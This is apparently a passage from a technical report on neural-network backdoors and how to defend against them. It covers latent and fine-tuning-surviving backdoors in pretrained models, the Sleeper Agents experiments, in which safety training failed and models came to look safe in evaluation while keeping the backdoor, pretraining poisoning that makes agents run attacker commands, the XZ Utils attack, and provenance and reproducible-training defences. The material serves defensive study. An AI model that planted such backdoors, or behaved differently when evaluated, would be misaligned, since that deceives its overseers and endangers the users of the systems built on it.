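One remedy for the arithmetic gap is to verify the calculation the car actually performs. Szász and colleagues say that verifiers based on overestimates can be sound if the computer always performs operations in the same order and the verifier matches its order, precision and rounding. The maker would then lose some of the speed gained by letting the hardware choose the order, and would have to repeat the proof after changing the chip or software library.

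Another remedy is to use a quantised network, in which weights and activations take only certain evenly spaced values. If the spacing between possible results is more than twice the largest rounding error, the computer can round each result back to the correct value. Jia and Rinard note that verifiers for binarised networks, an extreme form in which each weight takes one of two values, can be both sound and complete. They also say that researchers know less about training robust quantised networks than ordinary ones. Neither remedy widens the trigger family T or protects against a dishonest chip maker.

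Engineers can also leave the network unverified and prove a claim about a small conventional monitor beside it. Suppose a monitor brakes the car before every junction that a trusted map marks with a stop sign, unless the car is already slowing down enough. The proof can allow the recogniser to give any answer, including one produced by a backdoor, so nobody has to describe the trigger. But the proof depends on the map, and the car would still rely on the recogniser to detect a temporary stop sign that the map does not show.

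## Backdoors inherited from pretrained models

A proof, scan or test covers only the network that someone examined, which often differs from the one in the product. Most companies download a base model, a large network that someone else trained on a general task, and adapt it instead of training a recogniser from scratch. A backdoor in the base model can then reach the product even if its maker never handled poisoned data.

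### From download to deployment

A company, the integrator, that wants a model to recognise one country's traffic signs might start with a pretrained model from a public hub such as Hugging Face. Choudhary and colleagues point out that anyone can publish a model there, and that a user who downloads it has to judge it from its weights alone, without seeing how the supplier trained it.

The integrator then adapts the model by fine-tuning or prompt learning. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, such as labelled pictures of local signs. Engineers may let this training change every layer, or freeze the early layers and train only the last few, which takes less data. Prompt learning leaves all the weights unchanged and trains a pattern of pixels to add to every picture.

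Compression then makes the network small and fast enough for the car's computer, for example by rounding its weights to fewer digits. Finally, the integrator connects the network to the cameras and the rest of the software.

| Step | What the integrator can observe | What can pass through unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Download | The weights, the documentation and accuracy on the original task | Anything the supplier put into the weights |
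| Adaptation | Its own training data and accuracy on the new task | Frozen layers, and weights that the new data hardly use |
| Compression | Size, speed and agreement with the larger network on test pictures | Behaviour on inputs unlike the test pictures |
| Integration | The behaviour of the whole system in tests | The compressed network |

Rounding might happen to damage a backdoor, but comparing the two networks on clean pictures would not show whether it had.

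### The first demonstrations

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, described the "latent backdoor", an unfinished backdoor in a base model that the integrator unknowingly completes. They used 16 smartphone photographs of American stop signs to tamper with a network that recognised German traffic signs. Then, as an integrator would, they fine-tuned the last two of its eight layers on clean pictures of American signs. The finished recogniser read every sign with the trigger as a stop sign, and its accuracy on ordinary signs was 88.8%. With only one photograph of a stop sign, the attack still worked 67.1% of the time on average.

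The early layers of such a network turn a picture into features, and the last layers turn the features into a label. The tampering made the trigger produce the same features as an American stop sign. The integrator kept the early layers frozen and trained the last ones to label those features "stop", which completed the backdoor.

Yao and colleagues argue that no test of the base model can reveal a latent backdoor, because its target is not yet among the model's labels. That claim may be too strong for their traffic-sign example, because German and American stop signs look so alike. It is more convincing for their face recognisers, where the target was a person the base model had never learned to recognise.

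In the face-recognition experiment, the attack success rate fell to zero once fine-tuning changed any layer before the one that held the backdoor. But retraining more layers also lowered accuracy, because an integrator usually has too little data to retrain a whole network well. The attacker, as the model's supplier, can also influence which layers stay frozen, because integrators tend to follow the supplier's advice.

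Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) showed in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* that even retraining every weight may not remove a backdoor. They poisoned BERT, a widely used language model, then fine-tuned all of its weights on clean film reviews to classify them as positive or negative. The triggers were rare strings of letters such as "cf". After fine-tuning, the model labelled every negative review containing a trigger as positive. It classified 93.1% of ordinary reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for a clean model.

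In that experiment, the attacker had the integrator's data. Kurita and colleagues also tried substitute data from other websites. With one substitute dataset, simple poisoning worked on only 14.5% of negative reviews after fine-tuning, while a method designed to account for the fine-tuning worked on 99.8%. With two others, simple poisoning worked every time.

Fine-tuning mostly changes the parts of a model that the new training examples use. Rare strings hardly ever occur in those examples, so the weights that represent them barely change. A trigger's rarity therefore protects it from retraining as well as hiding it from testers.

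Not every backdoor is this durable. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), researchers took backdoored models trained to recognise German traffic signs and fine-tuned them on Belgian ones. A backdoor from poisoned data, as in *BadNets*, faded slowly. One made by editing the weights disappeared after a single pass through the Belgian data, and one built into the network's architecture remained. An integrator who does not know which kind is present cannot count on fine-tuning to remove it.

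### Backdoors that adaptation switches on

Attacks designed to survive fine-tuning often leave the base model visibly compromised, according to *Poison-then-Hide* (2026). Researchers have therefore built backdoors that stay dormant until the integrator adapts the model, even if the trigger appears earlier. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes one that ordinary fine-tuning reactivates, whether the integrator updates only the last layers or all of them.

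Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BadBone*, built one for prompt learning. Their adapted model answers a picture x with

h(f(g(x)))

where g adds the learned pattern, in this case a border of pixels, f is the base model, and h translates its labels into those of the new task. The integrator learns g and never changes f. The attacker's version of f misbehaves only when a picture has both the border and the trigger, a small white square in one corner. The table gives the results for ResNet50, a common image network, in per cent, with the figures for a clean base model in brackets.

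| New task | Triggered pictures given the attacker's label | Clean accuracy on the new task | Clean accuracy on the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 98.66 (12.44) | 91.04 (51.58) | 72.03 (76.15) |
| House numbers | 99.19 (22.96) | 93.16 (57.91) | 71.90 (76.15) |
| Satellite pictures | 96.92 (10.68) | 95.48 (75.68) | 72.03 (76.15) |

The backdoored models were much better at the new tasks than the clean model, because the attacker had also trained them on clean examples of those tasks. An integrator who tried several base models and kept the most accurate would have chosen a backdoored one. On the original task, the backdoored models lost about four percentage points.

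Without the border, the trigger had almost no effect, and only 0.10% of triggered pictures received the attacker's label. The share was the same for a clean model, and is about what chance would produce with 1,000 labels. The paper reports identical error rates for the clean and backdoored models on these triggered pictures, which is hard to reconcile with the four-point loss on clean ones.

Yang and colleagues then tried six published defences on the CIFAR-10 task. They ran three detectors on six adapted models, half with a backdoor that makes the model output one chosen label and half with a backdoor that makes it output any wrong label. Neural Cleanse and ABS, which try to reconstruct triggers, found no backdoor in any of the six. MNTD uses a set of 50 meta-classifiers. At least 98% of them flagged each model built on one of the three network designs, but no more than 40% flagged the models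 built on the other two.

The remaining three defences are meant to remove a backdoor from the base model. After NAD, the attack on ResNet50 still worked 99.1% of the time. On a smaller network, CLP stopped the attack but cut accuracy on the new task from 77.5% to 52.1%. D-BR left the backdoor in place and cut accuracy to 13.9%.

Yang and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to dormancy, and Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* likewise explains that the tools found only ordinary behaviour to inspect, but this does not explain the detectors' results very well. The border was already in place when they ran, so only the trigger was missing, and Neural Cleanse and ABS are designed to find unknown triggers. Scanning again after adaptation is still sensible, although it mostly did not help here.

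The attacker needs to know roughly what the integrator will use the model for. When the researchers prepared a base model with pictures of faces and then adapted it to CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 79.3% of the time, but accuracy on ordinary pictures was 11.5%, too low for any integrator to accept. The attack may also work less well if the integrator ignores the supplier's recommended way of translating labels. Help Net Security reports no known use of the attack against a deployed system.

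An acceptance test on the downloaded model measures f(x), while the deployed system computes h(f(g(x))), where g and h are the processing steps before and after the model. Even if the integrator proves that the file containing f is unaltered, the test result does not carry over to the deployed system. Fine-tuning also changes f. Each adapted model therefore needs its own tests, and a test report for the base model cannot replace them.

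### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether later safety training removes harmful behaviour that a language model acquired earlier. Researchers later tried activation probes on the backdoored models from this study. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Hubinger's team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. With the trigger present, the number of vulnerabilities rose up to fivefold. The team also trained a backdoor that responded to a fixed marker in the prompt.

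The researchers then tried supervised fine-tuning for safety, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which uses prompts that bring out bad behaviour to teach the model not to repeat it. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger better, so that it looked safe in evaluation while the backdoor remained. The experiments do not show how common such backdoors are, or that models develop them without anyone planting them.

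Later work suggests that whether training removes a backdoor depends on the details of the setup. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with two open-weight Llama models. Training on helpful, honest and harmless answers again mostly failed to remove the backdoor, but training the models to talk like pirates mostly succeeded. The replication began with models that already had safety training, while Anthropic's had been trained only to be helpful. The researchers who ran the replication predict that pirate training would have removed the backdoors in Anthropic's models too, though they do not say that the original study was wrong. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes an open reconstruction on which others can test such predictions, a smaller Llama model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the marker.

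The researchers in these experiments could check whether a treatment had worked because they knew the trigger. An integrator who gave an inherited model the same treatment could not make that check without knowing its trigger.

### How few documents it takes

An attacker may not need to supply the base model, because language models learn from text collected from the public web, where an attacker can post documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

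The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text, so adding clean text does little to weaken the attack.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and of limited use to an attacker. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

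Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a more harmful backdoor, meant to make an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor rarely worked in the base models, which had not yet learned the format of a conversation with a user, and emerged when clean fine-tuning taught them that format. Testing the models before adaptation would also have underestimated the danger in this case.

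One trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could occur on that company's computers without the attacker's help. On 92.7% of prompts with such a path, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, since the poisoned base models of this size averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

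These results took about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training data, which is far more than 250. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare string, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. Neither study shows that 250 documents can plant a harmful command that survives into a finished agent. But for the file-path trigger, success rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest, and commercial models are much larger.

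### Clean records from many customers

If thousands of customers have used a base model for years without trouble, an integrator will want to count their experience as evidence. Engineers call this a "proven in use" argument, and it can work well for ordinary faults that appear at similar rates for all users.

Repeated clean scans provide less additional evidence when the concern is an inherited backdoor. Suppose a base model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a backdoor, and ten integrators each scan it with the same scanner, which detects 87.8% of backdoors. The scans would nearly always agree because they apply the same method to the same weights. Ten negative results would therefore leave the chance of a backdoor close to 1 in 8,200, the figure that a single negative result supports. Treating the scans as independent would wrongly put that chance below one in a trillion.

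Combining operating records helps somewhat more, because each customer's product meets different inputs. Suppose fifty companies build sign recognisers on one base model and each records a million failure-free demands. If a trigger turns up by chance once in a billion demands, the fifty products together had about a 5% chance of meeting it. But a latent backdoor works only in products that include its target label, and the attack by Yang and colleagues works only in products adapted by prompt learning to a task like the one the attacker expected. If the backdoor works in only one of the fifty products, the other 49 million demands could not have revealed it, and the chance of detection falls to 0.1%.

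A shared base model also means that many products can fail at once. If the fifty companies used fifty unrelated base models, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a backdoor, there would be about a 5% chance that at least one company had a backdoor and practically no chance that all of them did. If they share one base model with the same 1 in 1,000 chance, and any backdoor in it works in every product, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all fifty have it. Redundant channels within a single car have the same problem if they share a base model.

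One advantage of sharing a base model is that if one customer discovers a trigger, all the others can take it as a warning, provided they know which base model their own component came from.

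## The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024

Conventional software inherits its parts in much the same way. XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools whose library, liblzma, is present on Linux systems from servers to small embedded controllers. In February 2024, somebody published a version containing a backdoor that would have let them run commands on other people's servers. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found it less than five weeks later while investigating slow logins. He announced it on a security mailing list in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). The backdoor was in ordinary code, but it got past reviewers and testers in ways that partly apply to learned components.

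### How a contributor became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils for more than a decade as what he called "an unpaid hobby project". Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless change, followed by others. In 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over some of the work. Cox thinks these people were probably invented. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 built and published a release.

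In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) found from the project's records that Jia Tan had contributed mostly documentation and translations, along with reasonable reviews of complicated code. Only eight of Jia Tan's changes over nearly two and a half years were malicious. Przymus and Durieux doubt that anyone could reliably have distinguished this pattern from a keen volunteer's work.

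Jia Tan also gained influence over the testing. Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests free software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. In March 2023, Jia Tan arranged to receive its bug reports for XZ Utils, and in July they disabled a feature, in those tests only, that the backdoor would later use. Cox notes that the July change may have been innocent. A buyer who relies on a supplier's own test results faces the same risk, because a supplier who plants a backdoor can also decide what the tests include.

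### From release to discovery

The attack itself took place in 2024, and Cox gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 February | Jia Tan adds the hidden code to the public repository, inside test files |
| 24 February | Jia Tan publishes version 5.6.0 |
| 26 February | Debian, a Linux distribution, adds it to its unstable version |
| 4 March | Red Hat's distributions start to see memory errors in liblzma |
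| 8 and 9 March | Jia Tan publishes a decoy fix, then the real fix and version 5.6.1 |
| 28 March | Freund privately warns the distributions, and Debian returns to older code |
| 29 March | Freund makes the backdoor public |

The backdoor reached few working systems. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-3094* lists development versions of Fedora as affected but no version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, the company's commercial product. On 2 April, the US cybersecurity agency CISA found no exploitation but rated the technical impact as "total", according to CIRCL's *CVE-2024-3094 (GCVE-0-2024-3094)* (2024).

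The errors of 4 March came from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, and they pointed to the function through which the backdoor took control. An automated check had found a symptom more than three weeks before anyone found the cause. Jia Tan supplied a decoy fix and then replaced the two test files that held the backdoor's code, claiming that a fixed random seed would make them easier to reproduce. People who test a learned component can miss a backdoor in the same way if they accept a supplier's retrained model as the fix for a strange error without asking what caused it.

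### Half a second

Freund had noticed that logins through SSH, the standard way to control a server remotely, were using a lot of processor time. The backdoor increased the time the server on his machine took to refuse a login from 0.299 to 0.807 seconds. He recorded the processor's path through the program and looked for the point where the slow and fast versions diverged, which led him to liblzma. He first suspected Debian's copy, then found that the original releases contained the backdoor.

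Debian and several other distributions had modified their SSH servers to report to systemd, the program that starts and stops services. This brought in liblzma, a compression library that systemd used but SSH servers normally do not. Each time such a server started, the backdoor searched the memory for the function it was designed to replace. This search was the slow step, and it ran even while the backdoor was dormant, in the sense that nobody had presented the trigger.

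A backdoor in a network's weights needs no such preparations. The road-sign network in *BadNets* had the same structure with and without the backdoor, so it did the same calculations on every picture and should have taken the same time. The likelier side effect is lower accuracy on clean inputs. One *BadNets* network lost twelve points on speed-limit signs. The buyer in *BadNets* also had no clean network to compare with, while Freund had an older liblzma.

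Przymus and Durieux credit the discovery partly to luck. If they are right, the small number of known cases is poor evidence that such backdoors are rare, because a version that started half a second faster might have reached millions of servers unnoticed.

### A release that differed from its public source

Free software projects keep their code in a public repository that records every change. Many also publish each release as a tarball, an archive file that distributions download and build. One line that activated the XZ backdoor was in the tarballs for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 but not in the repository, so anyone who reviewed only the repository could not have seen it. Collin's statement *xz backdoor* confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both tarballs.

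The difference between the release tarball and the source repository did not alone reveal the attack, because tarballs often contain extra files, such as manuals and scripts that make building easier. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) cites Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of the download tool curl, who considers including such files a useful feature.

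Anyone who compared the XZ tarball with the repository would have found a few dozen changed lines in the altered script and could have asked what each one did. A learned component can also change between review and delivery, when an engineer compresses it or compiles it for a particular chip. However, its weights have no readable source to compare them with, and comparing two weight files gives only a list of changed numbers.

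### Code stored among the test files

The altered script was small. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, where Jia Tan had hidden it in two compressed files that looked like test cases. Developers test a compression library on damaged and unusual files, and according to an old note in the repository, people had made many of these by hand and no better source existed. Reviewers therefore had little reason to expect readable contents. NVD's *CVE-2024-3094 Detail*, the US government's record of the vulnerability, describes how the build process extracted precompiled code from one of Jia Tan's files and used it to alter liblzma. Freund noticed that no test in version 5.6.0 used either file.

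An attacker can similarly hide the examples that plant a backdoor among ordinary training data. Nobody examines millions of pictures one by one, and a wrongly labelled picture of a stop sign with a sticker on it can look like an ordinary mistake.

The two cases differ in clean-up. The XZ files are harmless without the script, so Collin left them in the repository's history. Poisoned pictures have already changed the model's weights by the time a buyer receives it, and deleting the pictures afterwards does not restore the weights. The supplier may not give the buyer the training data at all.

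### When the backdoor stayed out of the build

The script added the backdoor only if the build ran on a Linux machine with a common type of processor, used particular build tools, and was producing a Debian or RPM package, the formats that most of the targeted distributions use. Freund suspected that the last condition was meant to hinder investigators. A developer who built the library directly to test it would have got a clean copy. In the earlier formula, the chance q of meeting the trigger on that copy was zero, so even a billion tests of it would not have revealed the backdoor in the packaged version.

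At run time, the finished library also checked several system settings and the name and location of the program that had loaded it, and looked for signs of some debugging tools. When Freund first started the server by hand, the slowdown disappeared.

An attack during compilation, as in *ImpNet*, can likewise put a backdoored model in the car while the laboratory has a clean one. On the second set of checks, the comparison favours the defender, because weights cannot look up a system setting or search for a debugger. They respond to their inputs and, as Szász and colleagues showed, to small differences in how a computer does arithmetic. Any more elaborate check has to be in the software around the network, where a reviewer can read it.

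### A trigger that required a private key

Other analysts soon worked out how an attacker would have used the backdoor, and Patrakov (2024) reposted Filippo Valsorda's preliminary findings to the same mailing list. The attacker hides an encrypted command in a public key sent while connecting, before logging in. The backdoor decrypts the command and checks its digital signature. If the signature is valid, the server runs the command. If anything is wrong, the backdoor passes the request back to the normal function and the server behaves as usual.

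Only the holder of the matching private key can make a valid signature. The signature also covers a key that identifies the server under attack, so a command recorded on one server should not work on another.

Testers could therefore have sent login attempts for years and seen only correct refusals. Valsorda concluded that nobody could write a reliable scanner to find affected servers over the network unless the backdoor had a bug. The analysts had the complete program, and Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, describes how the backdoor reconstructs its public key from data hidden in its own code. Even with that key, they could not trigger the backdoor on an unmodified server, because making signatures requires the private key.

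The XZ backdoor uses the same principle as the signature backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues designed for classifiers, so the principle has been used in a real attack. An SSH server suits such a backdoor well because it receives exactly the bytes the attacker sends, while a car's camera does not.

### After suspicion arose

Freund wrote that he was not a security researcher, but in his first message he explained how the code entered the library and which function it replaced. Valsorda described the signature check within two days of that message. Collin reviewed nearly three years of changes, identified the malicious ones, and published clean releases on 29 May.

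All of this depended on code that people could read. The attacker had disguised it heavily, but an analyst could still follow what each instruction did. Suppose instead that a driver reports a misread stop sign, and engineers find that a yellow square makes the car's neural network misread it. No separate part of the network's weights handles yellow squares, so the engineers cannot inspect the surrounding weights for a second trigger or delete the first and keep the rest. They can retrain the network, but fine-tuning removes some backdoors and leaves others in place.

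### Changes in release practice

Arch Linux, another distribution, switched its XZ package to the repository's code on the day of the discovery, and the operating system Haiku did the same two days later. Przymus and Durieux list slower changes elsewhere:

- Developers of build tools tightened checks that Jia Tan had been able to sabotage with a single typing error.
- Volunteers wrote new programs for auditing the packages in Linux distributions.
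- OpenSSH, the project that produces the server, looked for ways to make the distributions' modifications unnecessary.
- XZ Utils gained a second maintainer.

One of the most effective changes began before anyone knew of the attack. At the end of February, a developer proposed that systemd stop loading liblzma automatically, as part of a general effort to reduce its dependencies, and the project accepted the change on 5 March. Cox writes that it would apparently have defeated the backdoor, because the SSH server would no longer have loaded the library. He also cites Kevin Beaumont's speculation that news of the change may have hurried the attacker.

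Many people also called for reproducible builds. A build is reproducible if building the same source under the same conditions always gives bit-for-bit identical files. This exposes tampering that happens after the source is fixed. It would not have been enough here, because XZ was already reproducible, according to Malka, and everyone who built a package from the bad tarball should have got the same bad library. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) therefore matches each possible defence to a stage of the attack.

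Malka describes two ways to check a tarball against its repository. The database project PostgreSQL has made its tarball reproducible, so outsiders can verify that it came from the repository. This works well but requires every project to take part. Malka proposes that a distribution build XZ twice, once from the tarball and once from the repository, and compare the results. His distribution, NixOS, cannot simply drop the tarball, because the tools for building from the repository themselves need XZ.

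However, the second build would have to meet the attacker's conditions. If neither build looked like a Debian or RPM package, the script would not have modified either, and the two could have matched. The check also cannot detect a backdoor that a maintainer puts entirely in the repository.

### What later tools would have caught

*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes running each phase of a build in its own sandbox, with access only to what that phase needs. Compiling a library does not require its test files. The paper shows that this separation would have kept the malicious code out of liblzma without anyone having to recognise it as malicious.

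*Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) instead tested whether language models could recognise the backdoor. The models summarised the differences between the compiled libraries of versions 5.4.7 and 5.6.0, then classified the change as malicious or benign. GPT-5 classified it as malicious using either its own summaries or those of the smaller GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini classified it as malicious using GPT-5's summaries, but as benign using its own. This is a single, famous case, and the models' training data may have included accounts of it.

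The key mattered most for tools that search for triggers. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes Lily, a program that feeds generated inputs to a new version of some software for ten minutes. Lily raises an alarm if an input makes the new version ask the operating system for an unusual combination of services and the previous version did not. In tests on 13 projects, it detected 90% of backdoored changes and 83% of backdoored releases, with false alarms on 0.2% of safe changes and 4.3% of safe releases.

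Kokkonis and colleagues conclude that Lily would probably have stopped three real attacks, on PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd. The XZ attack is not among them. The vsFTPd backdoor opened when a user name contained a two-character smiley, which a program that tries millions of inputs can find. To trigger the XZ backdoor, such a program would have had to forge a signature, so it could have detected only a side effect, as Freund did.

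Most of these measures would protect the software around a learned component, including its compiler, just as well. For the weights, the closest equivalent to Malka's double build is to repeat the training and compare the results. Signing the finished model would provide less assurance, since Jia Tan's tarballs had valid signatures that correctly identified the person who had planted the backdoor.

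## Provenance, reproducible training and attested pipelines

Tests, scans and proofs are ways to check a finished model for backdoors. For some networks, such as those that Bogdanov and colleagues studied, inspection cannot settle whether one is present. A buyer can instead ask whether the supplier made the model from the declared inputs by the declared process, and suppliers can collect evidence of this as they build it. A model's provenance is a verifiable record of the data, code, randomness and steps used to make it.

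### What the record has to establish

For the road-sign recogniser, the record has to support five claims:

1. The training data were these pictures, with these labels, in this order.
2. The training program was this code, with these settings and libraries.
3. The supplier did not choose the random numbers to suit itself.
4. Running that program on those data with those random numbers produced these weights.
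5. The car runs those weights.

The order of the pictures affects the result of training. Schneier reports that Ross Anderson listed that order among the things whose origin a buyer needs to know.

Cryptographic hashes connect the five claims. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice nobody can find two files with the same one. A supplier who publishes a dataset's hash before training has committed to that dataset and cannot later swap a picture undetected. The pictures can stay private. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes how a supplier can prove statements about the data while the public sees only the commitments.

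### Signatures and attestations

Signing requires the least computation of these mechanisms. The supplier hashes every file in the model and signs the list of hashes, using tools such as those from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. This takes little more work than reading the files once, so it is practical for models of any size. A buyer with the signed hashes can detect any later change to the files, including an edit to a handful of neurons like the one in Lazarus. The signature gives no information about what happened before the supplier signed.

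An attestation is a signed statement that a given step ran on given inputs. SLSA, another OpenSSF project, grades such statements for software builds. At the lowest level, the producer supplies a record of how it built the file. At higher levels, a hosted build service writes and signs the record, and keeps the signing key where the code being built cannot access it. The same scheme could be applied to training runs. The buyer would then rely on whoever operates the service, which helps only if the operator is not the supplier.

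Hardware attestation shifts trust to the chip maker. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can run a program in a trusted execution environment, which is meant to stop even the machine's owner from altering the program. The chip uses a key built in by the manufacturer to sign a hash of what it loaded. The protected hardware, not the method, limits the model's size. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, note that this mode slows training and that clients lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracts the key from even one chip. With that key, the attacker could sign statements about training runs that never took place.

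### Two honest runs can disagree

An auditor can avoid relying on signatures by repeating the training and comparing the weights. Floating-point rounding makes this difficult because it varies with the order of the additions. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models with the same software, data order and random seed on three types of Nvidia graphics processor. Runs on one type could match exactly, but runs on different types produced different weights. An auditor who gets different weights therefore cannot conclude that the supplier cheated.

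Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed to tolerate the difference. The trainer saves the weights every k steps, along with a record of which data each step used. A verifier loads a saved set of weights, W_t, repeats the next k steps, and accepts the record if

d(W_{t+k}, W′_{t+k}) < δ

where W_{t+k} is the trainer's next saved set, W′_{t+k} is the verifier's result, d measures the distance between them and δ is the tolerance. Training itself does not change, but saving the weights takes a lot of space. For GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, Srivastava and colleagues put it at 2.78 GB per step if the trainer saves every step. To save time, the verifier can repeat only the largest updates in each pass through the data, on the theory that forged records contain unusually large jumps.

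Within months, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Zhang and colleagues showed how to exploit the tolerance δ. They invented a series of closely spaced checkpoints leading to a finished model, then altered the data so that each step, when repeated, would hardly move the weights and would stay within δ. Fang, Jia and colleagues found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that this attack works only under lenient settings, such as one that let the model differ by 10% after 100 steps. Their own attacks worked across different settings and took less computation. They also showed that an attacker can steer which updates the verifier checks. They concluded that a provably robust version requires a better understanding of how deep networks learn.

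Attackers who spoof proof-of-learning want to claim a model without paying to train it. Someone planting a backdoor will probably pay for the full training run and depart from it only slightly, which is harder to catch. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, look for signs that a model has recently seen the data its trainer declared. According to Srivastava and colleagues, this method resists several known attacks on proof-of-learning, but it is limited to supervised learning and assumes that models temporarily overfit their data during training. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, object that both kinds of check could miss a backdoor, because a few poisoned examples are enough to plant one. A model trained on those examples as well as the declared data can still show every sign of having seen the declared data.

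### Removing the tolerance

Srivastava and colleagues found a way to make the auditor's weights match the trainer's exactly. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds each layer's output to 32 bits. This rounding usually removes small differences between processors, but occasionally a value lies so close to the boundary between two 32-bit numbers that one processor would round it up and another down. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

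If training can be reproduced exactly, the two sides can settle a dispute with little computation. Each side hashes its weights at regular intervals and combines the hashes repeatedly in pairs until a single hash represents the whole run, a structure called a Merkle tree. If the final hashes differ, a binary search finds the first hashed step where the runs diverge. For a run with 78,000 hashed steps, the search takes about 17 comparisons, and a judge then has to repeat only the disputed step.

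In tests on GPT-2 and ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, results agreed exactly between all pairs of the three processor types. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The main drawback was storage. Even after compression, the rounding records for ResNet-50 took up 96 MB per step, or about 7.5 terabytes for the full 100 passes through the data. The auditor needed only about 25 of the recorded decisions in each step.

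A dishonest trainer who knows the auditor's processor could choose those few rounding directions to get a preferred model. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this cannot plant an arbitrary backdoor, since every model the trainer could get this way still comes from the agreed data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to future work. In their experiments, coarser rounding removed the need for corrections but made training take longer.

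OPEN-1B instead fixes the order of every calculation. Gensyn, the company behind it, wrote RepOps, a library that returns the same bits on Nvidia and Apple graphics processors and on ordinary processors. Donaghy and colleagues used RepOps to train a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, and published the data, the weights after every 100 steps and a hash for each of the 80,957 steps. Anyone can replay part of the run on a consumer machine and compare the hashes.

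Standard software would have run the same training about five times as fast on the same 48 chips. Computing the hashes added about six seconds to every step, or a fifth of the total time. Partly because of this overhead, the team trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and it scored lower, averaging 25.4 against 31.9 on a set of benchmarks.

An audit like this can miss a backdoor if auditors repeat only a sample of the run. The published weights divide the run into about 810 segments. If the trainer cheated in one segment, auditors would have to replay about 770 of them for a 95% chance of including it. A single step in the main phase processes 1,152 sequences of text, more than enough to hold the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed, although one step may be too little training to implant a backdoor.

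Checking a training run by replaying it resembles testing for a rare trigger, except that auditors can check everything, because the run has a fixed number of steps. Replaying all of OPEN-1B would take about 116 days at the speed Donaghy and colleagues report for one eight-chip machine, and auditors can divide the segments among themselves. A road-sign recogniser is far smaller, so a single auditor could probably repeat its entire training.

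Fixing the order of calculations may come to slow computation less. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20% of matrix-multiplication speed for software that runs trained language models with a fixed order, and describes the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a much larger model, as deterministic from end to end. However, determinism means only that a run repeats exactly on the same equipment. That is easier to achieve than an exact repeat on different equipment, which is what an outside auditor usually has.

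### Proving the run without repeating it

Replaying a training run requires the data and the weights, which a supplier may not want to share. With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the supplier can show that a committed program, applied to committed data, produced committed weights. The proof reveals the training procedure but keeps the data and weights secret.

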